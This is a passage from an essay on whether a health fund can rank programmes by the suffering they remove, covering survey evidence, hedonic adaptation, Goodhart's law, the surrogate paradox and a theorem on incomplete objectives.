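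A correlation between suffering and utility supports only the first condition. If, among patients who suffer equally, the ones who live longer are better off, then suffering fails the second condition, however closely it correlates with utility. Vianna and Rangel point out that nobody can test this condition when the target is unobservable, so researchers have to argue for it from what they know about the subject. The fund's staff can test whether suffering leaves out anything that predicts life satisfaction, but not whether it leaves out anything that matters to overall value.

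The correlation between suffering and life satisfaction depends on how much suffering varies in the sample. Suppose the correlation is −0.52 in a sample that runs from healthy people to people in agony. If suffering varied half as much and the relation was otherwise the same, the correlation would be −0.29. A fund choosing between two treatments for similar patients therefore can't expect suffering to predict life satisfaction as well as it does in a broad survey.

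A test is circular if both measures come from the same question, which can happen without anyone noticing. Health services often calculate QALYs from the EQ-5D questionnaire, which asks about five aspects of health, including pain or discomfort. Suppose a quality-of-life score adds up five unrelated answers that vary equally, and one of them is about pain. The pain answer will correlate with the total at 1/√5, or about 0.45, even though it is unrelated to the other four.

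*The relationship between fatigue, pruritus, and thirst distress with quality of life* reports a link that may be partly circular in this way. Among 411 dialysis patients in Iran, those who suffered more from fatigue, itching and thirst had a lower quality of life. The full statistical model, which also included how well patients kept to their treatment, accounted for 68.5 percent of the variation in quality of life. But the researchers measured quality of life with a 12-question health survey that includes questions about energy, pain and low mood. Part of the link between fatigue and quality of life may therefore exist because both were measured with questions about tiredness.

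### Where suffering and life satisfaction agree

Between September 2024 and March 2025, 485 people answered an online pilot survey run by Leighton's Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering. They separately rated their current suffering, physical pain, happiness and life satisfaction from 0 to 10. The last column of the table shows how often each rating would rank two people in the same order as life satisfaction does, if the ratings followed bell curves.

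| Rating | Correlation with life satisfaction | Pairs of people in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.63 | 72% |
| Suffering | −0.52 | 67% |
| Physical pain | −0.28 | 59% |

Suffering passes the test of relevance, but ranking by suffering alone would put about a third of pairs in the wrong order. The true correlation could be stronger than the measured one, because people answer carelessly or inconsistently. If 30 percent of the variation in each rating were random noise, the correlation without the noise would be about −0.74. The true correlation could also be weaker than measured, because everyone gave all four ratings in one sitting, and someone in a bad mood might have rated everything more negatively.

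Physical pain predicts utility much less well than suffering does, so a fund that counts days of severe pain has reason to doubt its measure. Happiness predicts utility better than suffering does. Happiness and suffering had a correlation of only −0.40, so people who suffered little were not always happy. A hedonist who ranks outcomes by suffering alone would leave out the better predictor.

The fund has to rank health problems and programmes rather than individual people, and the agreement is closer for these rankings. *Putting Different Price Tags on the Same Health Condition* (Powdthavee and van den Berg, 2011) used a British survey that interviewed the same households year after year. The sample included 22,169 people aged 16 to 65, who said which of thirteen kinds of health problem they had and whether their health limited their work or daily activities. They rated their life satisfaction,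 their satisfaction with their health, and their health compared with other people of their age. They also answered twelve questions about the past few weeks, such as whether they had lost sleep over worry or felt constantly under strain.

For each of the four measures, Powdthavee and van den Berg estimated how much lower people with each problem scored, and ranked the problems by the size of the effect. The rankings by life satisfaction and by recent feelings had a correlation of about 0.9. Even the two rankings that agreed least, by life satisfaction and by health compared with others, had a correlation of 0.65. Depression and anxiety ranked first on two measures and very high on the other two.

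Of the four measures, the questions about recent feelings come closest to measuring suffering, so the correlation of 0.9 is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank illnesses by the suffering they cause. It is slightly inflated, though, because one question is whether people have been feeling unhappy and depressed, and one of the health problems is depression.

### Same order, different sizes

Powdthavee and van den Berg then turned these effects into money. Suppose a health problem lowers someone's life satisfaction by h points, and satisfaction rises by c points for each unit of the logarithm of income. If her income is y, the extra income that would restore her former level of satisfaction is

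y(e^(h/c) − 1)

For problems with the arms, legs, hands or back, this came to about £7,000 when they measured life satisfaction and over £9 million when they measured satisfaction with health.

The exponential explains much of the gap. On an income of £15,000, h/c would have to be about 0.38 to give £7,000 and about 6.5 to give the larger sum, so a 17-fold difference in the ratio becomes a 1,400-fold difference in the price. The ratio can be very large because money hardly affects how satisfied people are with their health; for example, no realistic pay rise will make someone satisfied with a bad back.

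Life satisfaction also generally gave lower prices than recent feelings did. Powdthavee and van den Berg had expected this because income affects how people judge their lives more than it affects their feelings. The gap wasn't always large. On both measures, skin conditions and allergies came to between £5,000 and £6,000, and diabetes to between £3,000 and £6,000. If health services need prices, Powdthavee and van den Berg would use life satisfaction, partly because one can imagine someone paying the sums it gives, though that is little evidence that the sums are right. They also warn that people's well-being may affect their income and health, as well as being affected by them.

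Life satisfaction may not be proportional to utility either. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked 300 people in the UK to rate the lives of five imaginary people. The best-off person loves their work, family and sport, and got a median rating of 10. The worst-off person is too ill to work, always lonely and often short of money, and got a median of 2. The other three got 4, 6 and 8.

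The participants also imagined medical decisions, half of the time before rating the lives. For example, they could stay in the life rated 6, or accept a treatment that would lead to the life rated 8 if it worked and the life rated 4 if it failed. The researchers started with a 1 in 2 chance of failure and lowered it until the participant accepted. If someone is indifferent when the chance of failure is p, the loss matters (1 − p)/p times as much to her as the gain. The median participant refused at 1 in 2 and accepted at 1 in 5, so for this person the ratio is between 1 and 4. Cooper and colleagues estimated it at 2.2.

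They found about the same median for other steps on the scale. Someone whose ratio was exactly 2.2 at every step would have these utilities, with the worst of the five lives at 0 and the best at 1:

| Life satisfaction | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1 |

The five lives rank in the same order by life satisfaction and by utility, and the correlation between the two is 0.92. But raising life satisfaction from 2 to 4 adds more than ten times as much utility as raising it from 8 to 10. A fund that added up points of life satisfaction would count the two gains as equal. A relationship can therefore be very strong without being linear, and a fund that relies on it can still badly misjudge how much better one outcome is than another.

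In the gambles that didn't involve death, 79 percent of participants were averse to risk for themselves. Some of this may reflect a dislike of gambling, or a tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, rather than the value of the lives. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for this overweighting, the effect shrank but remained. They had to guess at the correction because they found no research on how people weigh probabilities below 1 percent. They also cite an earlier study that asked people to trade years of life instead of gambling, which also found a curve, though a milder one.

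### Illnesses people get used to

Suffering and utility can also diverge when people adapt. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, use the term "hedonic adaptation" for a reduction in how strongly good or bad circumstances affect people's feelings. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, write that in many studies, people with conditions as severe as kidney failure or paraplegia have reported moods fairly close to those of healthy people.

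The best-known example comes from Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, who needed a machine to clean their blood, and healthy people matched by age, sex, race and education. Both groups repeatedly recorded their mood on handheld computers for a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* reports that before the week began, the patients had estimated their typical mood at 0.78 and the healthy people at 0.67, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

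Healthy people who tried to predict how dialysis patients feel did not foresee how well the patients had adapted. According to the British Psychological Society, the patients did not understand this either, since they thought their mood would be much better if they had never been ill.

With groups this small, the researchers had only about an even chance of detecting a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations, so the patients may have been somewhat less happy. A question about mood may also miss a lot of suffering, because someone can be exhausted and thirsty and still describe her mood as fairly good. In *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease*, dialysis patients rated their symptoms by telephone four times a day for a week and reported more severe symptoms on the days they had treatment.

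Research on colostomies shows the disagreement with preferences more clearly. A colostomy diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues surveyed 195 patients, 100 of whom had since regained normal bowel function, and 567 members of the public. They used a time trade-off to measure how much each group valued life with a colostomy. The former patients valued it much less than the current patients did.

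The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, adds that the current patients were about as satisfied with their lives as the former patients, and that their moods were, if anything, better. Yet the current patients would have given up an average of 16 percent of their remaining lives to return to perfect health. Suppose a fund could reverse 100 colostomies in people with 20 years to live. The reversals would be worth 100 × 20 × 0.16 = 320 years of healthy life if valued by the patients' preferences, but almost nothing if valued by their moods.

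Adler thinks the patients probably care about healthy bowel function for its own sake, since they already know how life with a colostomy feels. If so, their feelings are an incomplete measure of their utility. But he concedes that they may overestimate how much happier they would be without a colostomy, in which case their preferences are mistaken. The dialysis patients seem to have made this mistake. The former colostomy patients have the advantage of having lived in both states, but they may remember life with a colostomy as worse than it was.

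The way people use rating scales could also create some of the apparent adaptation. *It must be awful for them* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2006) points out that people must decide what the numbers mean before they can rate a health condition, and that patients and non-patients often give very different ratings. If a patient who says 7 means "good for someone as ill as I am", she has changed her standard without feeling any better.

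How much suffering a condition causes also depends on whether people adapt to it. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed colostomy patients for six months, starting the week after their operations. The patients with permanent colostomies adapted, but those who might have theirs reversed did not. A fund that measured how much people suffer from permanent colostomies and applied the result to temporary ones would misjudge the suffering that temporary ones cause.

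Patients generally rate their own condition less harshly than other people do, but this seems to reverse for pain. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy* that patients in pain rated it worse than people without pain did. The researchers had expected this because pain has no clear outward signs and is easy to underestimate. The fund's staff therefore shouldn't assume that the pain clinic's patients will get used to their pain, or rely on the public's view of how bad it is.

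### When memory and experience disagree

In 1993 Kahneman and three colleagues asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. One lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The other began the same way but went on for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful but less so. The students then had to choose which trial to repeat, and 22 chose the longer one.

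The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus another half minute of pain. If people's choices show what has higher utility, the trial with less suffering had lower utility for these students. They seem to have judged each trial mainly by its worst and final moments, as Kahneman's colonoscopy patients did, and paid little attention to its length.

Here the choice looks like the faulty measure, because few people would want the extra 30 seconds if someone offered them "the same minute of pain, and then some more". A milder ending may leave a better memory, and people live with their memories for much longer than 90 seconds. That is a reason to count the memory as a benefit, possibly a large one for a patient deciding whether to come back for another colonoscopy, but it doesn't make the longer trial less painful.

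Memory can also distort the measure of suffering. Leighton's survey asked people how much of a year they had spent suffering at 9 or 10 out of 10. Among the 45 people with cluster headaches, which cause attacks of excruciating pain around one eye, the answers averaged 112 full days. Most people with the condition have attacks for only part of the year. Even with three hours of extreme pain per attack-day, someone who had attacks every day for three months would spend about 11 full days a year in extreme pain. Including the minority who have attacks all year round, the average would be about 17 days. The organisation concluded that people had probably overestimated, partly because they counted whole stretches of time as extreme when only parts of them were.

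Asking about the present moment avoids this problem but has the opposite one, because nobody is likely to fill in a questionnaire during a severe attack. Only one of the 485 people rated their current physical pain at 10, and that person didn't have cluster headaches. A fund that relied on either method alone could therefore be wrong about how much suffering there was, even before comparing it with utility.

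### When people choose to be less happy

People sometimes choose an option that they expect to make them less happy. Adler describes a 2012 study in which Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of imaginary options, such as an $80,000 job that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep and a $140,000 job that allowed only six. Participants said which option would give them a happier life (or, in some samples, a more satisfying one) and which they would choose. The two answers matched 83 percent of the time on average. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of what people chose, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped predict their choices.

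If happiness and preference both followed bell curves, 83 percent agreement would correspond to a very high correlation of about 0.86. But the figure may overstate the link, because the same person answered both questions in a row and may have wanted to seem consistent. In a study of real decisions, the same researchers questioned medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students gave significantly different weights to things like prestige, location and stress when they ranked the hospitals than when they predicted how happy each one would make them.

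Other evidence of this kind is harder to interpret. Adler notes that parents are on average no happier than childless adults, yet many people choose to have children. They may value having children for its own sake, or they may wrongly expect children to make them happy. Benjamin and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking people which option they thought would make them happier, as well as which they would choose. If someone chooses the better-paid job after saying that the other would make her happier, she isn't choosing it because she expects it to make her happier.

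People who choose hardship often seem to do so because they find it meaningful. Besides marathon running, MacKay mentions camping in the wilderness and completing a PhD in philosophy. There is some experimental evidence that people value meaning. Laura King and Christie Napa showed people career questionnaires that someone else had supposedly filled in, and asked how much they would like to have that person's life. Adler reports that the person's happiness and sense of meaning affected the answers much more than her income did. But King and Napa compared meaning with money, so we can't infer from their result how much pain people would accept for a more meaningful life.

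When people knowingly choose less happiness, a hedonist can say they are making a mistake, while a preference theorist will say the measure of happiness has left out something they care about. The preference theorist seems more convincing when people understand what they are giving up and don't regret it. However, chosen hardship is less of a problem for the fund than for someone who ranks whole lives by suffering, because the pain clinic's patients didn't choose their pain, and people who did choose theirs are unlikely to come to the clinic. Some definitions of suffering also exclude the marathon runner's welcome pain.

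### Severe suffering and average life satisfaction

Leighton's survey contains a more troubling mismatch between suffering and life satisfaction. The 42 people who currently had cluster headaches and named them as their main source of suffering rated their life satisfaction at 5.5 on average, slightly above the 4.8 for everyone in the survey. The 13 of them who said the condition was making them suffer at that moment rated their suffering at 7.2 on average, but still rated their life satisfaction at 4.8.

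Leighton takes this as evidence that life satisfaction is a poor measure of suffering. He thinks people who have learned to see the good side of their lives cope better, and many of these respondents belonged to a supportive community of patients. In his view, a life-satisfaction rating is people's judgment of their lives, subject to the usual biases, whereas the pain is something they experience.

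People who discussed the results online suggested other explanations. A question that asks people to compare their lives with the best life possible for them may lead someone with an incurable illness to imagine a best life that still includes it. The survey also could not include people who had killed themselves. Respondents may also be reporting their view of their lives accurately, because they care about more than how they feel. One critic proposed asking whether someone with cluster headaches and a life satisfaction of 5 would change places with someone in a poor country who rates her life at 2 but has no headaches. If he would, life satisfaction fails to measure something that matters, but if he wouldn't, it is hard to see why his suffering should take priority over her poverty.

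Leighton answered that such a choice means little unless the person knows what both lives are like, and he doubted that many people who had experienced cluster headaches would choose them. This is a fair objection to the test, but it applies equally to his own prediction. The samples are also very small, and many respondents came from support groups.

The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Three hours of attacks a day for three months take up about 3 percent of a year. If a person's suffering is 10 during the attacks and 2 the rest of the time, its simple average is only 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 2 = 2.24, so it isn't surprising that she is fairly satisfied with her life. Life satisfaction looks badly wrong only if, as Leighton thinks, severe suffering matters far more than a simple average implies. The survey can't show whether he is right.

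### Preferences or experience as the standard for health

Rating an illness by people's feelings can give a different result from rating it by their preferences, so someone has to decide which to trust. The economist Paul Dolan and Kahneman argued in 2008 that health services rely too much on preferences. A healthy person who imagines going blind tends to think about the shock of losing her sight, not about ordinary life ten years later. On this view, a health service should judge how bad blindness is by how blind people feel.

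The dialysis patients are good evidence for the first half of this argument, since even people who had the illness misjudged its effect on their mood. But the second half follows only if what matters is how people feel. Adler accuses some researchers of avoiding this question by using "utility" in two senses. They show that happiness surveys are good evidence of experienced utility, note that economists consider utility important, and conclude that governments should use the surveys, although most economists mean preference utility.

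The economist Richard Layard defends the second half openly. He argues that happiness is the only ultimate goal because it is self-evidently good, while we can always give a further reason for wanting health or freedom. Adler replies that something can be good both in itself and for what it leads to. Health makes people happier, but that doesn't show they have no other reason to want it. Layard also worries that a government with any other goal will be paternalistic, but Adler thinks the danger is greater when the goal is happiness. If treating depression raises happiness more than treating physical illness does, a government that aims only to maximise happiness has a reason to push people towards mental health care even when they would rather spend the money on their physical health.

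Adler thinks life satisfaction is poor evidence of preferences, so it can't easily settle the dispute. If Phyllis rates chocolate ice cream at 7 and Gina rates vanilla at 7, nobody can tell which flavour either of them prefers. Life-satisfaction surveys have the same weakness, because each person rates only the life she has. Adler would instead ask people to compare several possible lives directly, which also means they don't all have to use numbers in the same way.

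Dolan and Kahneman's objection applies here too, because people comparing lives have to imagine them. But researchers can reduce the problem by saying how each life feels. In preliminary work, Adler and Dolan asked people to rank imaginary lives described by income, length, health and how much of the time the person was in a good mood. Health affected the rankings most, followed by happiness. Since the descriptions already covered each person's mood, the result suggests that people value health for more than its effect on mood, although some may not have taken the descriptions at face value.

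The fund could use the same method to decide how to score cataract surgery. Its staff could describe a blind person and a sighted person who are in a good mood equally often, and ask people, including some who have lived with blindness, which life they would prefer. If most still prefer the sighted life, a measure of suffering leaves out something they care about, and the staff should keep abilities as a separate feature. If most have no preference, the surgery's 9 points for abilities may have rested on a mistaken belief about how unhappy blind people are.

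## What goes wrong when options are chosen by the amount of suffering

Suppose the fund's staff find that less suffering goes with higher utility among the people and places they have surveyed. If one district has less suffering than another, they should expect its people to be better off. But they want to choose the programme that removes the most suffering, and the correlation alone doesn't justify that, because a programme might reduce suffering without raising utility.

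Using suffering to choose between options can go wrong in two ways that using it to predict utility doesn't. When someone picks the option with the highest score out of many, that score is usually high partly because of errors, so she should expect it to overstate the option's utility. She may also reduce suffering by a method that played no part in the original data, such as a sedative, and the correlation between suffering and utility may not hold when that method is used.

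### The best of a hundred options

Suppose the staff compare 100 programmes, and that suffering removed and utility are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line with random scatter around it. If a programme is z standard deviations above average in suffering removed, its expected utility is r × z standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation between the two. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the programme that removes the most suffering has an expected utility about 2.5r standard deviations above average.

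| Correlation of suffering removed with utility | Expected utility of the best of 3 | Expected utility of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

A programme picked at random has an expected utility of 0 on this scale, so even a moderate correlation makes suffering a useful guide. In Leighton's survey, the correlation between suffering and life satisfaction had a size of 0.52. If the fund's 100 programmes had the same correlation, choosing by suffering would gain about 1.3 standard deviations, half the gain from a perfect measure. But at a correlation of 0.5, the chosen programme would still have about an 8 percent chance of being worse than the average programme.

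In the last row, where the correlation is negative, searching more options leads to a worse choice. The correlation could be negative if the programmes that removed the most suffering did so by making people too drowsy to enjoy anything. The programme chosen from 100 would then be the one that sedated people most.

The staff will also be disappointed if they expect the winning programme to be as good as its score suggests. Suppose each score is the programme's utility plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) shows that the genuine share of the apparent gain is r², where r is the correlation between score and utility, however many options there are. At a correlation of 0.5, the winner looks five standard deviations of utility better than average but is only 1.25 better.

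Suffering is also less useful for ranking the programmes on a shortlist, because it varies little among them, which weakens its correlation with utility. If the correlation is 0.8 across a large pool, it is only about 0.38 among the 1 percent of programmes with the highest scores.

### Goodhart's law and extreme errors

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a regularity in the data tends to break down once people rely on it to control events. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists them. In the fund's case, the mechanisms would work as follows.

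- **Regressional:** the top score is partly luck, as in the table above.
- **Extremal:** the relation between suffering and utility changes at levels nobody has observed.
- **Causal:** the staff change suffering in a way that doesn't improve utility.
- **Adversarial:** clinics that want grants learn to exaggerate how much suffering they remove.

The regressional problem looks mild when errors follow a bell curve, because very large errors are then extremely rare. Real errors may be heavy-tailed, with extreme ones much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose that 99 scores in 100 are exactly right, but one in 100 contains a typing mistake that inflates it by a huge and random amount. If a list contains any such mistakes, the option with the largest one will win, and its expected utility is only average.

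| Number of programmes compared | Expected utility of the winner if errors follow a bell curve (r = 0.8) | Expected utility of the winner if one score in 100 is hugely inflated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.0 |

A longer list of options leads to a better choice when errors follow a bell curve, but to a worse one when a few are enormous, because a longer list is more likely to include an enormous error.

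*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more general results for a score that equals the true goal plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top scores shrinks towards zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat heavier tail, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. If the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so stricter selection makes the result worse.

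Their analysis suggests a limit on how selective to be in the power-law case. With a correlation of 0.9, choosing less than about the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which no measure of suffering is likely to reach. These figures are a rough guide, and they don't apply if the errors are well behaved.

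Errors can also do damage without heavy tails if their size depends on how good the option is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives an example in which utility has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for options with a utility above 1 or below −1. For those in between, it has a normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Almost every option that scores above 5 has a utility between −1 and 1 and a large positive error. However high the required score, the options that reach it have an expected utility of no more than 1. If the same kind of error affected all options equally, the expected utility of those that reached the required score would keep rising with it. The fund's scores could have errors like those in the example if excellent and terrible programmes were evaluated carefully and ordinary ones weren't. *The Strong, Weak and Benign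 Goodhart's law* (2025) also finds that the outcome depends on both the error's tail and how the error is connected to the goal.

Measures of suffering can have heavy-tailed errors, depending on how the staff construct them. A patient's rating on a scale from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 10 points, but an estimate that multiplies people, hours and a weight for severity has no such limit. If the staff count Excruciating pain as 1,000 times as bad as Disabling pain, overestimating it by ten minutes adds the equivalent of almost a week of Disabling pain. The cluster headache patients reported several times as many days of extreme suffering as the usual pattern of attacks would allow. A fund that gives extreme suffering a very high weight may be right about what matters, but its ranking will be especially vulnerable to such mistakes.

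### Less suffering and lower utility

Measuring suffering more accurately won't help if an action reduces suffering but makes people worse off in another way. Hypothetically, if utility is a person's engagement with life minus their suffering, an action that reduces both will lower utility when engagement falls by more than suffering does.

| Person | Engagement | Suffering | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
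| Ada | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Cleo | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Cleo under deep sedation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before anyone is sedated, the correlation between suffering and utility across the three people is about −0.99. The best-fitting straight line predicts that lowering Cleo's suffering to 1 would raise her utility from 2 to about 7.8. Deep sedation lowers her suffering by 5 points, but her utility falls to 0 because she can no longer talk to her family or do anything else she values.

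This is a surrogate paradox, in which an action improves a proxy that correlates with the target but makes the target worse. The near-perfect correlation was misleading because all three people had almost the same engagement, so suffering accounted for nearly all the differences in their utility. The data couldn't show what would happen if engagement collapsed. With Cleo sedated, the correlation among the three is about +0.14, so using the regularity to choose an action has made it disappear.

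Even a causal link between suffering and utility doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox. As *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains, a treatment can make the outcome worse on average even if it improves the proxy on average and improving the proxy improves the outcome on average. Suppose a treatment lowers Dan's pain from 3 to 0 and raises Eve's from 8 to 10, so their total falls from 11 to 10. Less pain is better for both of them, and the treatment affects them only through their pain. But if badness is the square of the rating, each point of pain matters more at Eve's level than at Dan's, and the total badness rises from 73 to 100.

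*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions for spotting such cases, proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly. In Cleo's case, that harm is the loss of engagement. The second is whether something else might explain the link between proxy and outcome. For example, loneliness might make people report more pain and also make their lives worse. A painkiller would then help less than the correlation suggests, because the patient would still be lonely. The third is whether the treatment might change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on it, as with Dan and Eve.

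*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Applied to suffering, they are:

1. Among treated people, and also among untreated people, those who suffer less are at least as likely to have a utility above any given level.
2. For every level of suffering, treated people are at least as likely as untreated people to be below it.
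3. Among people with the same level of suffering, the treated are at least as likely as the untreated to have a utility above any given level.

Sedation breaks condition 3, because Ada and the sedated Cleo both have a suffering of 1, but Ada's utility is 8 and Cleo's is 0. The treatment given to Dan and Eve breaks condition 2, because nobody had a pain of 10 before the treatment. A fund can check condition 2 with data on suffering alone. Condition 3 is harder to check because it concerns the utility of treated people, which the staff hoped to avoid measuring. To check it, they need to study some treated people in detail or argue from what they know about the treatment.

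A treatment that passes on average may still harm some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) reports that other researchers have worked out limits on how many people could be harmed even though their proxy improves. If a painkiller makes 90 patients better off and leaves ten in Cleo's position, the fund's average will look excellent.

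### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

In the best-known medical case, people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes how this association led to the approval of a drug that suppressed the extra beats. Later trials found that the drug increased the risk of cardiac death.

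The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers recruited 2,309 heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms. They tried up to three drugs on each patient. In 1,727 patients, at least one drug suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients, who had all responded well as measured by the proxy, entered the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

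Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were killing patients. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo, so the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) and 26 among 743 on the placebo (3.5 percent), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

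VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, notes that this kind of paradox can arise even when the proxy and the outcome are strongly correlated. The extra beats remained a good predictor of who was at risk, but because the trial counted deaths, it showed that suppressing the beats with these drugs increased the risk. When the final results appeared, the researchers still didn't know how the drugs caused the additional deaths, so doctors who had asked VanderWeele's first question beforehand might well have answered "probably not".

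The result applies to two drugs in one group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for since extending it to people with other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. These doctors may be assuming that a relation found in one setting holds in another, which is similar to the mistake the trial exposed.

Suffering is a safer proxy than extra heartbeats in one respect. Many of the trial's patients didn't notice their extra beats, so suppressing the beats helped them only if it prevented something worse. Relief from pain is a benefit in itself on almost any view, but a painkiller that shortens life or dulls the mind can still do the patient more harm than good.

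### Why the features left out get worse

Cleo lost her engagement because nobody had included it in the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, pursuing an incomplete score drives every feature left out of it to its minimum. The paper describes a person giving a goal to a robot, but the same mathematics applies to a board giving a target to its staff.

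In their model, a state of the world consists of L features, each defined so that more of it is better, so the relevant feature here is freedom from suffering. Utility is continuous and rises with every feature. Resources are limited, and more of any feature uses up more of them, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every feature. Each feature has a minimum. The score depends on fewer than L features and rises with each of them. Whoever pursues the score keeps raising it until it can't go any higher.

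If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every feature left out of the score must be at its minimum. Suppose the score covers only freedom from suffering, and abilities are above their minimum. The staff could then raise the score by cutting abilities slightly and spending the saved resources on relieving suffering, so the world has not reached its final state.

Suppose utility is the sum of three features, each at least 0, whose squares add up to at most 75.

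| State | Freedom from suffering | Abilities | Years of life | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Highest score for suffering alone | 8.7 | 0 | 0 | 8.7 |

The staff can do a lot of good at first by relieving suffering in ways that reduce abilities. If they continue past the middle row, each further improvement in the score lowers utility, which ends up well below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a similar example with four features of a website that recommends content: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two features the score includes, utility eventually falls below its starting level.

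Utility falls only to 8.7 in the fund's example because no feature can go below 0, but the main theorem concerns cases where features can go much lower. For any level of utility, an omitted feature's minimum can be set low enough that fully optimizing the score brings utility to that level or below. This holds for every incomplete score if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that utility form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns to each feature guarantee this condition, given some further technical conditions.

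Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work. One is to hold every omitted feature at its current level. The score can then measure how utility changes with the remaining features, and any gain in the score is a gain in utility. But this can be very restrictive. At the starting point in the table, the fund has used all its resources, so it can't relieve any suffering without reducing abilities or years of life. It would have to stay at 13 and give up the chance of reaching 15.

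The other remedy is to update the score at each step so that it includes the features that bring the largest gain in utility per unit of resources. At the starting point, resources do seven times as much good when spent on suffering as on abilities, so a score for suffering alone is a good choice. Once all three features reach 5, no feature has priority and the staff should stop. The proof requires that each step be small and that the staff sacrifice an omitted feature only when the resources go to features in the score. Without the second requirement, they might destroy a great deal of ability for a tiny reduction in suffering, and the only safe instruction would be to stop immediately. Combining the two remedies, by changing only the most and least valuable features at each step and holding the others fixed, reaches the best possible state.

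Some of these assumptions fit the fund well, because its money is limited, its score leaves things out, and spending more on pain leaves less for eyesight. The assumption that more of every feature is always better fits less well, since extra years in agony can be worse than none. The biggest difference is that the fund has only three programmes to choose from, so it can't trade abilities for relief in ever smaller steps until no abilities remain. Its staff would also notice patients going blind and object, even though the score doesn't count blindness.

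Many programmes also improve several features together. Preventing measles, for example, reduces suffering, protects eyesight and saves lives. This is compatible with the theorem, because the trade-offs begin only once resources run short, but a fund with many cheap opportunities like this may be far from the point where suffering becomes a poor stand-in for utility. A national health service that orders every hospital to lower its patients' pain scores year after year is much closer to the theorem's assumptions, because it has many small choices to make and will probably use up the harmless ways of lowering the scores first.

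### An empty world

A world with nobody in it has no suffering, which is the lowest possible amount. In 1945 the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that public policy should concentrate on preventing suffering. R. N. Smart replied in 1958 that if minimising suffering were all that mattered, a ruler who could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race would have a duty to do so.

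A ranking by suffering puts an empty world first because it contains no suffering. As in the theorem, the feature in the score reaches its best level and everything left out disappears. This is also an extreme case of relying on a correlation outside the data that supported it. Among existing countries, less suffering may go with longer lives, more knowledge and more enjoyment, but an empty world is outside that data and has none of these things.

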